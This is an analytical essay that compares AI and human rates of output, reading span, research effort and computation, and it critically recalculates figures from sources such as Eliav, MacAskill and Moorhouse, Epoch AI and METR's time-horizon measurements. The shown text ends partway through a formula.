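Nvidia's A100 chip can read 2,039 gigabytes per second from its memory, according to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026). That is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits per second, or 1.6 trillion times the typist's rate. But a model with 7 billion parameters has to read all of them to write one token, and at 16 bits each they take up 14 gigabytes. The chip can therefore write at most about 145 tokens per second for a single user.

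The number of bits in those tokens depends on how they are counted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows 17 bits per token, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 128,000, and adds that compression would probably reduce this to less than one bit. At the typist's figure of one bit per character, a token carries about 3.8 bits.

| What is counted | Bits per second | Multiple of the typist |
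|---|---|---|
| Data read from memory | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 trillion |
| Tokens at 17 bits each | 2,500 | 250 |
| Tokens at one bit per character | 550 | 55 |
| Tokens after strong compression | under 145 | under 15 |

Memory traffic resembles the signals inside a brain, and nearly all of it is the same 14 gigabytes read repeatedly. Comparing it with the 10 bits per second of human output would be like counting everything a typist sees as typing.

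The maximum output speed for one user is memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model in memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that bandwidth rose about fourfold from the A100 to the B200. Nvidia announced those chips in 2020 and 2024, so bandwidth doubled about every two years, the same pace as Moore's law. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 immediately raises the maximum speed another fourfold, while making the model larger lowers it. With 70 billion parameters at 16 bits, even the fastest memory allows only a few tens of tokens per second, so a more capable model may well write more slowly than the one it replaces.

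A chip can also generate text for many users at once, because a single pass through the model's parameters can serve all of them. Its output is then limited by how fast it can do arithmetic, which allows on the order of 10,000 tokens per second for the smaller model, as much as nearly 4,000 typists produce. People can't think in parallel like this. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between senses and behavior would be less puzzling if people could have 1,000 thoughts at once, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't.

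None of these rates measures how good the decisions are. Choosing one of 32 legal chess moves conveys at most 5 bits of information, whether the move wins or loses the game.

### Context windows and the human span

Machines have a larger advantage in reading than in writing, because they can process the tokens of a text in parallel. An average adult reads about 5 tokens per second. Sixteen chips running Meta's Llama 3.1 read about 5,000 tokens per second and wrote about 1,000, according to figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

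Eliav (2026), in *The Cognitive Divergence*, a preprint from March 2026 that has not been through peer review, compares how much text people and models can handle at once. The machine quantity is the context window, the largest amount of text that a model can accept as input. It grew from 512 tokens for the original Transformer in 2017 to 2,000,000 for xAI's Grok 4.20 in February 2026. For people, Eliav defines an "effective context span", the amount of text that a reader takes in and understands while working on one document:

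span = reading time × 5.28 tokens per second × comprehension factor

The reading speed is well supported. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 meta-analysis of 190 studies found an average of 238 words per minute, which is 5.28 tokens per second at 1.33 tokens per word. Eliav estimated or assumed the other two inputs.

| Year | Reading time (seconds) | Comprehension factor | Span (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1,515 | 2.0 | 16,000 |
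| 2022 | 593 | 1.5 | 4,700 |
| 2026 | 284 | 1.2 | 1,800 |

The comprehension factor gives readers credit for going back over earlier passages. Eliav describes its values as modeling assumptions.

Eliav's reading times start from observations by Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine, and her colleagues, who recorded how long office workers stayed on one screen before switching. The average fell from 150 seconds in 2004 to 75 in 2012 and 47 in 2016–2020. Reading a document usually takes several such episodes, so Eliav also needed to know how many times a worker returns to it, which Mark's figures don't include. Eliav assumes about ten returns for 2004, but the reading times imply about 13 for 2020 and 6 for 2026.

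Mark's data end in 2020, and she interprets the last figures as a new equilibrium. Eliav extrapolates that reading time has since halved, from ten minutes to five. Eliav attributes the drop partly to AI tools and acknowledges that this is somewhat circular, since the result is then used to measure the gap between people and AI.

Dividing 2,000,000 by 1,800 gives the headline ratio of 1,111. Eliav tests six sets of comprehension factors and gets ratios from 667 to 1,587, but all six keep the assumed reading time of 284 seconds. If reading took ten minutes, the ratio with the 2022 factor of 1.5 would be about 420.

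A bigger problem, which Eliav also acknowledges, is that the ratio compares a machine's maximum with a person's average. Someone who reads at normal speed for eight hours gets through 152,000 tokens. The largest context window in the comparison is about 13 times that, or 13 working days of reading.

### How much of a long text models can use

A model that accepts 2,000,000 tokens may not use all of them well. Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that models answered questions most accurately when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the input. Accuracy fell by more than 30% when the passage was in the middle. The pattern appeared in six families of models.

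In July 2025 the company Chroma reported tests of 18 models on inputs of 10,000 to 500,000 tokens. All of them lost accuracy as the input grew, most steeply above 100,000 tokens. Eliav points out that Chroma benefits from this result because it sells database software that finds relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything, but the finding agrees with Liu's peer-reviewed work.

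Eliav counts a context window as usable up to the length at which accuracy has dropped 20% from its peak. For leading models this is 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, which gives a quality-adjusted ratio of 56 to 111, a twentieth to a tenth of the headline figure. Models released since Chroma's tests may do better. A person can read 152,000 tokens in a working day, which is in the middle of the usable range, so the remaining gap comes from comparing a model's whole usable window with five minutes of human reading. A person would forget much of a day's reading, but a fair comparison would have to test recall in both people and models.

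### The growth rate recalculated

Eliav fits an exponential curve to the context windows and reports a growth rate of 0.59 a year, which means a doubling time of 14 months and growth of 80% a year. Moore's law gives 41%. The fit does not match the data, however. Starting from 512 tokens, nine years at that rate gives

512 × e^(0.59 × 9) ≈ 104,000 tokens

which is a nineteenth of 2,000,000. The reported increase is 3,906-fold, or 11.9 doublings in nine years, one every nine months. A least-squares fit to the ten yearly figures in Eliav's table gives a rate of about 1.05 a year, or 2.9-fold growth, with a doubling time of just under eight months. That is far outside the published 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.67. Eliav also gives the average increase as 150 million tokens a year, when the table implies about 222,000.

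Even with these corrections, context windows have grown faster than Moore's law, and the paper understates the difference. This is also true of the usable window. If the 2017 model could use its whole window, the usable length rose from 512 tokens to between 100,000 and 200,000, doubling every 12 to 14 months.

A constant rate still describes the growth of the context window poorly. The window stayed at 512 tokens from 2017 to 2018, then doubled every year until 2021. Between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, it grew from 4,096 to 1,000,000 tokens. Two thirds of the doublings since 2017 happened in those 15 months. In Eliav's yearly series, the window then stayed flat from 2024 to 2025, and the next doubling took two years, the pace of Moore's law.

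That series omits Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which the paper's appendix lists with a window of 10,000,000 tokens in April 2025. With Scout included, the record rose tenfold that spring, and no later model in the appendix, which runs to March 2026, came close to Scout's window. Faster-than-exponential growth would require the doubling time to shrink steadily, and it does not do so in either version of the series.

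Software changes probably explain most of the jump. A Transformer compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Engineers found a way to make these comparisons in small blocks without storing all the results, which removed much of the memory needed. They also adopted a way to encode each token's position that works better on texts longer than those in training. Such changes can raise a limit very quickly once, but it won't necessarily keep rising at the same speed.

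### The effect of an assumed decline

The ratio in Eliav's comparison accelerates partly because the human span falls. The last column of this table shows the ratio with the human span held at its 2017 value.

| Year | Context window | Assumed human span | Ratio | Ratio with a fixed span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 512 | 13,500 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2020 | 2,048 | 9,000 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 2023 | 100,000 | 4,500 | 22 | 7 |
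| 2024 | 1,000,000 | 3,500 | 286 | 74 |
| 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 400 | 74 |
| 2026 | 2,000,000 | 1,800 | 1,111 | 148 |

The ratio of the context window to the human span rose by 40% between 2024 and 2025, entirely because of the assumed fall in the human span from 3,500 to 2,500 tokens. The window didn't grow, and the difference between the two increased by only 1,000 tokens, or 0.1%.

On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of context window to human span grows at the window's growth rate plus the span's rate of decline. In Eliav's table the span falls by 1,500 tokens every year from 2017 to 2023, a loss that rises from 11% of the span in the first year to 25% in the last. The ratio would therefore grow faster than exponentially even if context windows grew at a constant rate. At the average decline of 1,300 tokens a year, the span would reach zero during 2027 and the ratio would become infinite.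 Eliav expects the decline to slow before then, but the shrinking span also causes the ratio's acceleration up to 2026.

The ratio of context window to human span grew about 29,000-fold from 2017 to 2026. Longer windows account for a factor of 3,906, and the assumed decline in the human span accounts for a factor of 7.5. The decline has much less effect on the date when the window overtook the human span. Eliav puts that date at around November 2022. If the span is held at its 2004 value of 16,000 tokens, the date moves to June 2023, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 with a window of 16,384 tokens.

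## Growth of AI and human research effort compared

Context window and writing speed describe a single running copy of a model. AI companies run many copies at once, and can run more with more chips. Some writers therefore compare all the AI systems in operation with all human researchers, or with everyone alive.

### The 25-fold estimate

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares the growth of AI research effort with that of human research effort. It measures AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers needed to contribute as much as all AI systems do. AI reaches parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would.

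Their growth rate has two factors. The first is effective training compute, which grows more than 10-fold a year because training compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithms improve about threefold. They assume developers use this entire gain to make models of the same ability need less computing power, so the same chips can run 10 times as many copies a year later. The second is inference compute, the computing power available for running models, which grows about 2.5-fold a year.

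10 × 2.5 = 25

The AI population could therefore grow 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse convert this into growth in research effort by assuming that effort rises in proportion to the number of copies and that research keeps a constant share of inference compute. They consider the first assumption reasonable but see "room for disagreement".

MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25 is probably too low. It leaves out improvements made after the main training run, which Anthropic informally estimates at another threefold a year, and developers could also choose to run fewer but smarter copies. To illustrate the value of ability over numbers, they cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players.

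The factor of 10 may be too high. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it by noting that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and that less than three years later a better model cost $0.04. Part of that 500-fold fall came from cheaper hardware, which is already included in the factor of 2.5. They also note that, under the usual scaling results for language models, halving the cost of running a model takes four times the effective training compute. A 10-fold increase in that compute therefore makes models only 3.2 times cheaper to run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues got the same figure from prices after removing the effects of hardware and competition. With 3.2 in place of 10, the AI population grows 8-fold a year.

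The factor of 2.5 may be too low. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, recently grew 4.6-fold in a year. Multiplying that by 10 gives 46-fold growth.

### What "600 times faster" means

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by no more than 4% a year, and conclude that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster. A 25-fold yearly rise in AI research effort is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%. The 4% figure is close to the average that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found for 1930 to 2015.

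Comparing doubling times gives a much smaller ratio, about 82 to 1. AI effort growing 25-fold a year doubles every 2.6 months, while human effort growing 4% a year doubles every 17.7 years.

ln 25 / ln 1.04 = 3.22 / 0.0392 ≈ 82

The figures of 600 and 82 are both correct. If AI and human research effort were equal today, AI would add 600 times as much new effort as people over the next year. AI effort would double 82 times in the time it took human effort to double once.

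The ratio of 600 applies only to growth over one year. Over one month, AI effort grows 31% and human effort 0.33%, a ratio of 94. Over two years, the ratio is about 7,600. The ratio of doublings is 82 over any period, so it is the better measure of relative speed. Both ratios rise if human research effort grows more slowly, even if AI effort keeps growing at the same rate. If human growth fell to 1% a year, roughly the growth rate of the world's population, the one-year ratio would rise from 600 to 2,400 and the ratio of doublings from 82 to 323.

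MacAskill and Moorhouse also give ratios for several scenarios. In doublings, these scenarios differ much less.

| Scenario | Yearly growth of AI effort | Published ratio to human growth | Ratio in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 25-fold | 600 | 82 |
| Next decade, AI does not speed up its own progress | 12-fold | 300 | 63 |
| Next decade, AI speeds up its own progress | 50-fold | 1,000 | 100 |
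| Decade after parity, conservative | 5-fold | 100 | 41 |

Growth of 25-fold a year is 4.6 doublings a year, about nine times the pace of Moore's law. Even 8-fold growth is six times that pace, though neither rate is faster than exponential.

Total research effort can still accelerate for a while, even if human and AI effort each grow exponentially at a constant rate. Suppose AI effort starts at a thousandth of human effort and each keeps its current growth rate. The total then grows 6% in the first year, 60% in the second, 10-fold in the third and 23-fold in the fourth, so its doubling time shrinks each year. The acceleration stops once AI supplies nearly all the effort and the total grows at AI's own rate of 25-fold a year.

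### From clock speed to total computation

The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, written when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip, explains why it is wrong to conclude from clock speeds that AI thinks millions of times faster than a person. People sometimes draw this conclusion because the clock in an AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, while a neuron fires between 1 and 100 times a second.

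A chip does almost nothing useful in one clock cycle. On Nvidia's A100, fetching a number takes about 30 cycles from the nearest cache and 200 to 350 from the next. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model has around 100 layers with at least two such multiplications each, and each layer can start only after the previous one finishes.

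200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

That is about nine times as fast as an average adult reads, and the speed has changed little since. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts several leading models at roughly 30 to 60 tokens per second for each user.

An engineer who works on AI chips objected in the essay's comments that this limit comes from sharing hardware. The engineer estimated that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in the network could run about a million times faster than the brain. For a model the size of GPT-3.5, it would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The essay's author considered this speculative, and the engineer agreed that slower, shared hardware makes more economic sense. The objection concerns hypothetical machines, so the clock-speed comparison still doesn't hold for existing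 ones.

The essay recommends comparing total operations instead. With 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, all human brains together perform

8 × 10⁹ people × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 16 million H100s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100, their combined peak was 1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s. The estimate leaves out smaller manufacturers and older chips, but the companies it covers supply most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*.

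| Human total | FLOP/s | AI chips at the end of 2025 divided by human total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million researchers | 10²² | 1.6 |
| Everyone, at 10¹³ per brain | 8 × 10²² | 1/5 |
| Everyone, at 10¹⁵ per brain | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1/500 |
| Everyone, at 10¹⁷ per brain | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1/50,000 |

By the middle estimate for everyone alive, AI computing capacity would have to double nine times to equal the human total. According to Epoch AI, it recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, AI chips would match all human brains in mid-2032, compared with late 2043 at the pace of Moore's law. The gap has narrowed since the end of 2025. Manufacturers sold the equivalent of about 4.5 million H100s in the last quarter of that year, according to figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the equivalent of about 33 million H100s was in operation by the end of September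 2026, and the ratio of AI to human computing capacity had risen from 1/500 to 1/240.

The first row shows why these totals should not be read as measures of research output. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that there are roughly ten million working researchers, so by the end of 2025 AI chips had more computing power than all those researchers' brains combined. AI still contributed less research than they did, because many of the chips were serving ordinary users and the models running on them could not do everything a researcher does.

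### Thought-hours

David Gilmore proposed a unit closer to what models produce, the "thought-hour", which converts tokens into human thinking time. In *When Will AI Outthink Us?*, the futurist Mark van Rijmenam summarizes the estimate that people produce about 1.9 trillion thought-hours a year and that AI could overtake them in as little as ten years. The human total equals a billion people each thinking for 1,900 hours a year, or everyone alive thinking for about 40 minutes a day.

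AI may already have caught up by this measure. Epoch AI calculated that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which provide about 40% of all AI computing power, could have generated 20 billion tokens per second for short requests at the end of 2025, or 500 million for very long ones, running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. If an hour of thought is worth 10,000 tokens, somewhat less than a narrator speaks in an hour, that is between 1.6 trillion and 63 trillion thought-hours a year.

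Estimating from actual use gives a similar result. Epoch AI cites an estimate that AI providers process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, mostly text that the models read. If models write one token for every eight they read, they write about 18 quadrillion a year. That is equivalent to 1.8 trillion thought-hours, almost exactly the human figure.

A comparison in thought-hours does not show that AI now does as much valuable thinking as humanity, because a thought-hour spent summarizing search results counts as much as one spent on a proof. The AI total also depends heavily on the conversion rate, and it would be nine times as large if it included the tokens that models read.

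The growth rate doesn't depend on the conversion. Token use has grown about 10-fold a year and the capacity to serve a model of fixed size has grown 3.4-fold a year, both much faster than Moore's law. Token use has grown more slowly than the 25-fold a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse give for the AI population, but the models producing those tokens have also become more capable.

### Whether more copies mean more research

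The main objection to all these totals is that many copies of a weak system may not be able to do the work of one researcher. If a model cannot tell a promising question from a dead end, 25 copies of it cannot either. Kasparov's victory over tens of thousands of weaker players supports this objection as much as it supports the case for smarter models.

MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid part of the problem by applying their growth rate from the point of parity, when AI already does almost all the intellectual work of research. Before parity, the 25-fold figure describes how many copies could run but is a poor guide to how much research they do. The web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that high scores on science questions don't show that models are close to replacing researchers, and that further scaling may bring smaller gains.

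Measuring AI effort in equivalent researchers can overstate the contribution of a system that excels at only one task. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that matching one year of its output by experiment would have taken 300 billion hours of research. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 15 years of work for all ten million researchers in the world. AlphaFold was a major advance, but it did not move science as a whole forward by 15 years, because predicting protein structures is only a small part of what researchers do.

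Even perfect copies of researchers would get in one another's way and run out of easy discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in a standard economic model, in which S is research effort, Y is the level of technology and α is a constant:

growth rate of Y = α × S^0.75 × Y^(−2.4)

The exponent 0.75 reflects duplicated work, so 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. The exponent −2.4 means that each advance takes more effort than the last. To get a century of technological progress in a decade, research effort must first jump 21.5-fold, which makes progress ten times as fast, and then grow 40% a year to keep up that pace. Together, these increases multiply effort by about 600 over the decade. This figure is unrelated to the "600 times faster" above.

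The model also treats thinking as the only input, but research needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that must run one after another, such as drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments could advance fast enough to raise the average. In other fields, AI could reanalyze old data, use simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most informative experiments. To allow for these obstacles, they raise the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold over the decade, and still consider a century of progress in that time more likely than not.

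The allowance is a guess, and the result depends heavily on how quickly extra thinking stops helping. In a footnote, they credit the economist Phil Trammell with an alternative in which technological progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Under this alternative, multiplying effort by ten million raises the yearly growth of technology from 1.5% to 19.6%, slightly more than the 15% required. This calculation doesn't account for discoveries becoming harder to find, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once it does. If this alternative is right, it matters little whether AI effort grows 25-fold or 8-fold a year.

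### A hundredfold slowdown

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would still grow far faster than before. Whether this is true depends on what slows down.

If the annual growth rate of AI effort falls by a factor of 100, from 2,400% to 24%, AI effort grows 8.6-fold in a decade. If human and AI effort start out equal, their total grows fivefold over that decade, compared with 1.5-fold for human effort alone, so the claim holds. The claim fails if each doubling instead takes 100 times as long, because AI effort then doubles every 21.5 years. That is growth of 3.3% a year, slower than the 4% for human researchers.

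AI would not deliver a century of progress in a decade under either reading, because 8.6-fold is far short of 600-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own conservative scenario assumes a much milder slowdown, in which growth falls from 25-fold to 5-fold a year. That halves the number of doublings, but effort still rises about ten-million-fold in the decade after parity. In their model, this produces more than 300 years of progress at the current pace.

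For a century of progress to fit in a decade, AI research effort would have to grow 600-fold over that decade, or 0.92 doublings a year. Current trends give 4.6 doublings a year, so growth could be five times slower and still be enough. If the requirement is 10,000-fold, growth could be 3.5 times slower. If the AI population is currently growing only 8-fold a year, these factors fall to 3.3 and 2.3.

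## The length of tasks AI can complete, in human working time

Running more copies of a model speeds up research only if each copy can finish a useful piece of work on its own. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take skilled people. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart of these horizons to Moore's law, as the exponential curve that has come to represent a technological boom.

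### How METR measures a horizon

METR's current test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR describes how it gets these times in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions and generally the same tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.

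Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. For each model, METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

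A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average, and a model's success rate varies widely between individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

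The human baseline is also less demanding than it sounds, because the people METR times are new to each task. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would need less time.

### Success half the time or four times in five

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). After a correction in March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of 0.59. That β gives a 90% horizon of 18 minutes and a 99% horizon of 19 seconds. The 99% figure should not be taken literally, because METR has too few very short tasks to measure such high success rates, but it illustrates why the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% threshold.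 He argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability is the main problem with current AI and that the usual chart doesn't address it.

If β stays the same, the choice of threshold does not affect the growth rate, because every horizon is a fixed fraction of h. METR reports similar trends at 50% and 80%. But the fraction has varied between models. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes; its 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about 10.

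The method of fitting the curve may explain part of the difference. METR tried counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR also tried using the same slope (β) for all models, which predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than its other methods did. That gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio close to GPT-5's.

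### The growth rate

METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. O'Neill and colleagues compared this doubling time with Moore's law. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original 170 tasks with the current 228 and estimated the rate again.

| Period starting in | Tasks | Doubling time (days) | Yearly factor | Doublings for each one under Moore's law |
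|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Old | 196 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 2019 | New, with old values for models before 2023 | 196 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | Old | 165 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 2023 | New | 131 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| 2024 | Old | 109 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 2024 | New | 89 | 17 | 8.2 |

The last column assumes a two-year doubling for Moore's law. All of these rates are far above it.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, which had penalized steep curves. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat and overstated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Its effect on the growth rate is small. Even if the newest horizon in the January table fell by the full 20% and the earliest since 2024 stayed the same, the doubling time since 2024 would rise from 89 days to about 93.

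Forecasts depend heavily on which of these rates continues. The 2025 paper predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a month in early 2027, and at 196 days in early 2028. At the pace of Moore's law, it would take until 2033.

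### Whether the doubling time is shrinking

The doubling times in the table fall from 196 to 131 to 89 days as the starting date moves forward, but the three periods overlap and all end with the same fast stretch, so they are not independent evidence of faster-than-exponential growth. The next table avoids the overlap by comparing successive models, using METR's estimates on the new tasks. Only the last estimate includes the March correction, which would lower the other recent estimates somewhat.

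| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval | Doubling time since the row above (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 3–10 | 830 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 | 190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 | 300–3,960 | 60 |

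The horizon barely grew for more than a year after GPT-4, then rose steeply, but its growth did not keep accelerating. It doubled every 80 days from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 97 days from there to Opus 4.6. A single speed-up in 2024 fits this better than a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The trend since 2024 is so steep because it is measured from the end of the flat period, which leaves out the pause before the rise.

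Reinforcement learning could plausibly explain a change of pace in 2024. In this kind of training, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever worked. In the second half of that year, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained this way to reason at length before answering. Developers were then using little computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could scale it up much faster than training as a whole. If this explanation is right, growth should slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget.

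The choice of tasks also affects the apparent speed-up. Since 2023, the doubling time has been 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time on the old tasks at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which is a gentler acceleration than the January figures suggest.

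Human time may also be an uneven scale for how hard a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the flat region between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the sudden rise in their time horizons in 2024 may come from the uneven scale. The flat region cannot explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already past it.

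The evidence for that later growth depends on the least certain estimates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. If GPT-5's horizon is held fixed, horizons doubled between the two models about once a year at the lower end of that interval and every six weeks at the upper end.

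The average rate over several years is much more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend allowing for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, because the times of people who finished a task understate its difficulty when many others could not finish it. An error that changes every horizon by the same percentage shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

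If stronger professionals took on the longer tasks, which has not been tested, an average professional would need more time for those tasks than METR recorded. Recent horizons would then be too low compared with earlier ones, and true growth would be faster than measured.

### The argument for an infinite horizon

Some forecasters expect faster-than-exponential growth for reasons that don't depend on the recent data. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has argued that an AI better than people at everything could do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon with a fixed doubling time never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is possible by some date, growth must become faster than exponential before then.

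The project itself has pointed out a weakness in this argument. METR's definition compares a model's success rate with a fixed threshold, not with people's success rate. If an AI has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, it completes half of all 69-hour tasks. Cutting the risk to 0.1% raises the horizon to 690 hours, but the horizon stays finite unless the risk is zero. People also make fatal mistakes on long projects, so an AI could outperform everyone and still have a finite horizon.

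The argument works for a different measure, the longest task on which a model succeeds at least as often as people do. That length becomes infinite once the model does at least as well as people on tasks of every length. METR's series doesn't track that length, and the argument doesn't show when the curve would start to bend.

The AI Futures Project's other argument is about what it calls meta-skills, the general abilities that let people carry out projects of any length. If a model acquires them, going from one-year to two-year tasks should take less additional training than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, considered it unreasonable to give even 5% weight to a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's measurements, leaving aside the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. A member of the AI Futures Project largely agreed about the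 data, which he thought hardly distinguish exponential from faster-than-exponential growth. He said he based his belief in faster-than-exponential growth on the conceptual arguments.

Measurements so far give little support to the accelerating curve. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic fits for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fit much better. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the accelerating line in *AI 2027* showed a horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes at 80% success. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of just over an hour.

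### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue the opposite in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released in November 2025. A sigmoid grows almost exponentially at first, rises fastest at its inflection point and then levels off. The inflection point of their curve is 6 June 2025, eight months before they published in February 2026.

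The study's sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, around June 2025. Leading models released around then had horizons of 94 to 109 minutes on the old tasks, so the ceiling should be between three and four hours. METR had already estimated a horizon of 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5 on the same tasks in December 2025, but the study's data end with the model before it. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the new tasks.

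The sigmoid fit the earlier data well partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured the error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight, whereas Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in minutes. Missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% then adds about 300 to the total, while missing a 5-minute horizon by the full 5 minutes adds only 25. The curve therefore follows the last few models, and the early years have almost no effect on it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it is not fair to compare errors between curves fitted in such different ways.

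Their main model has two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

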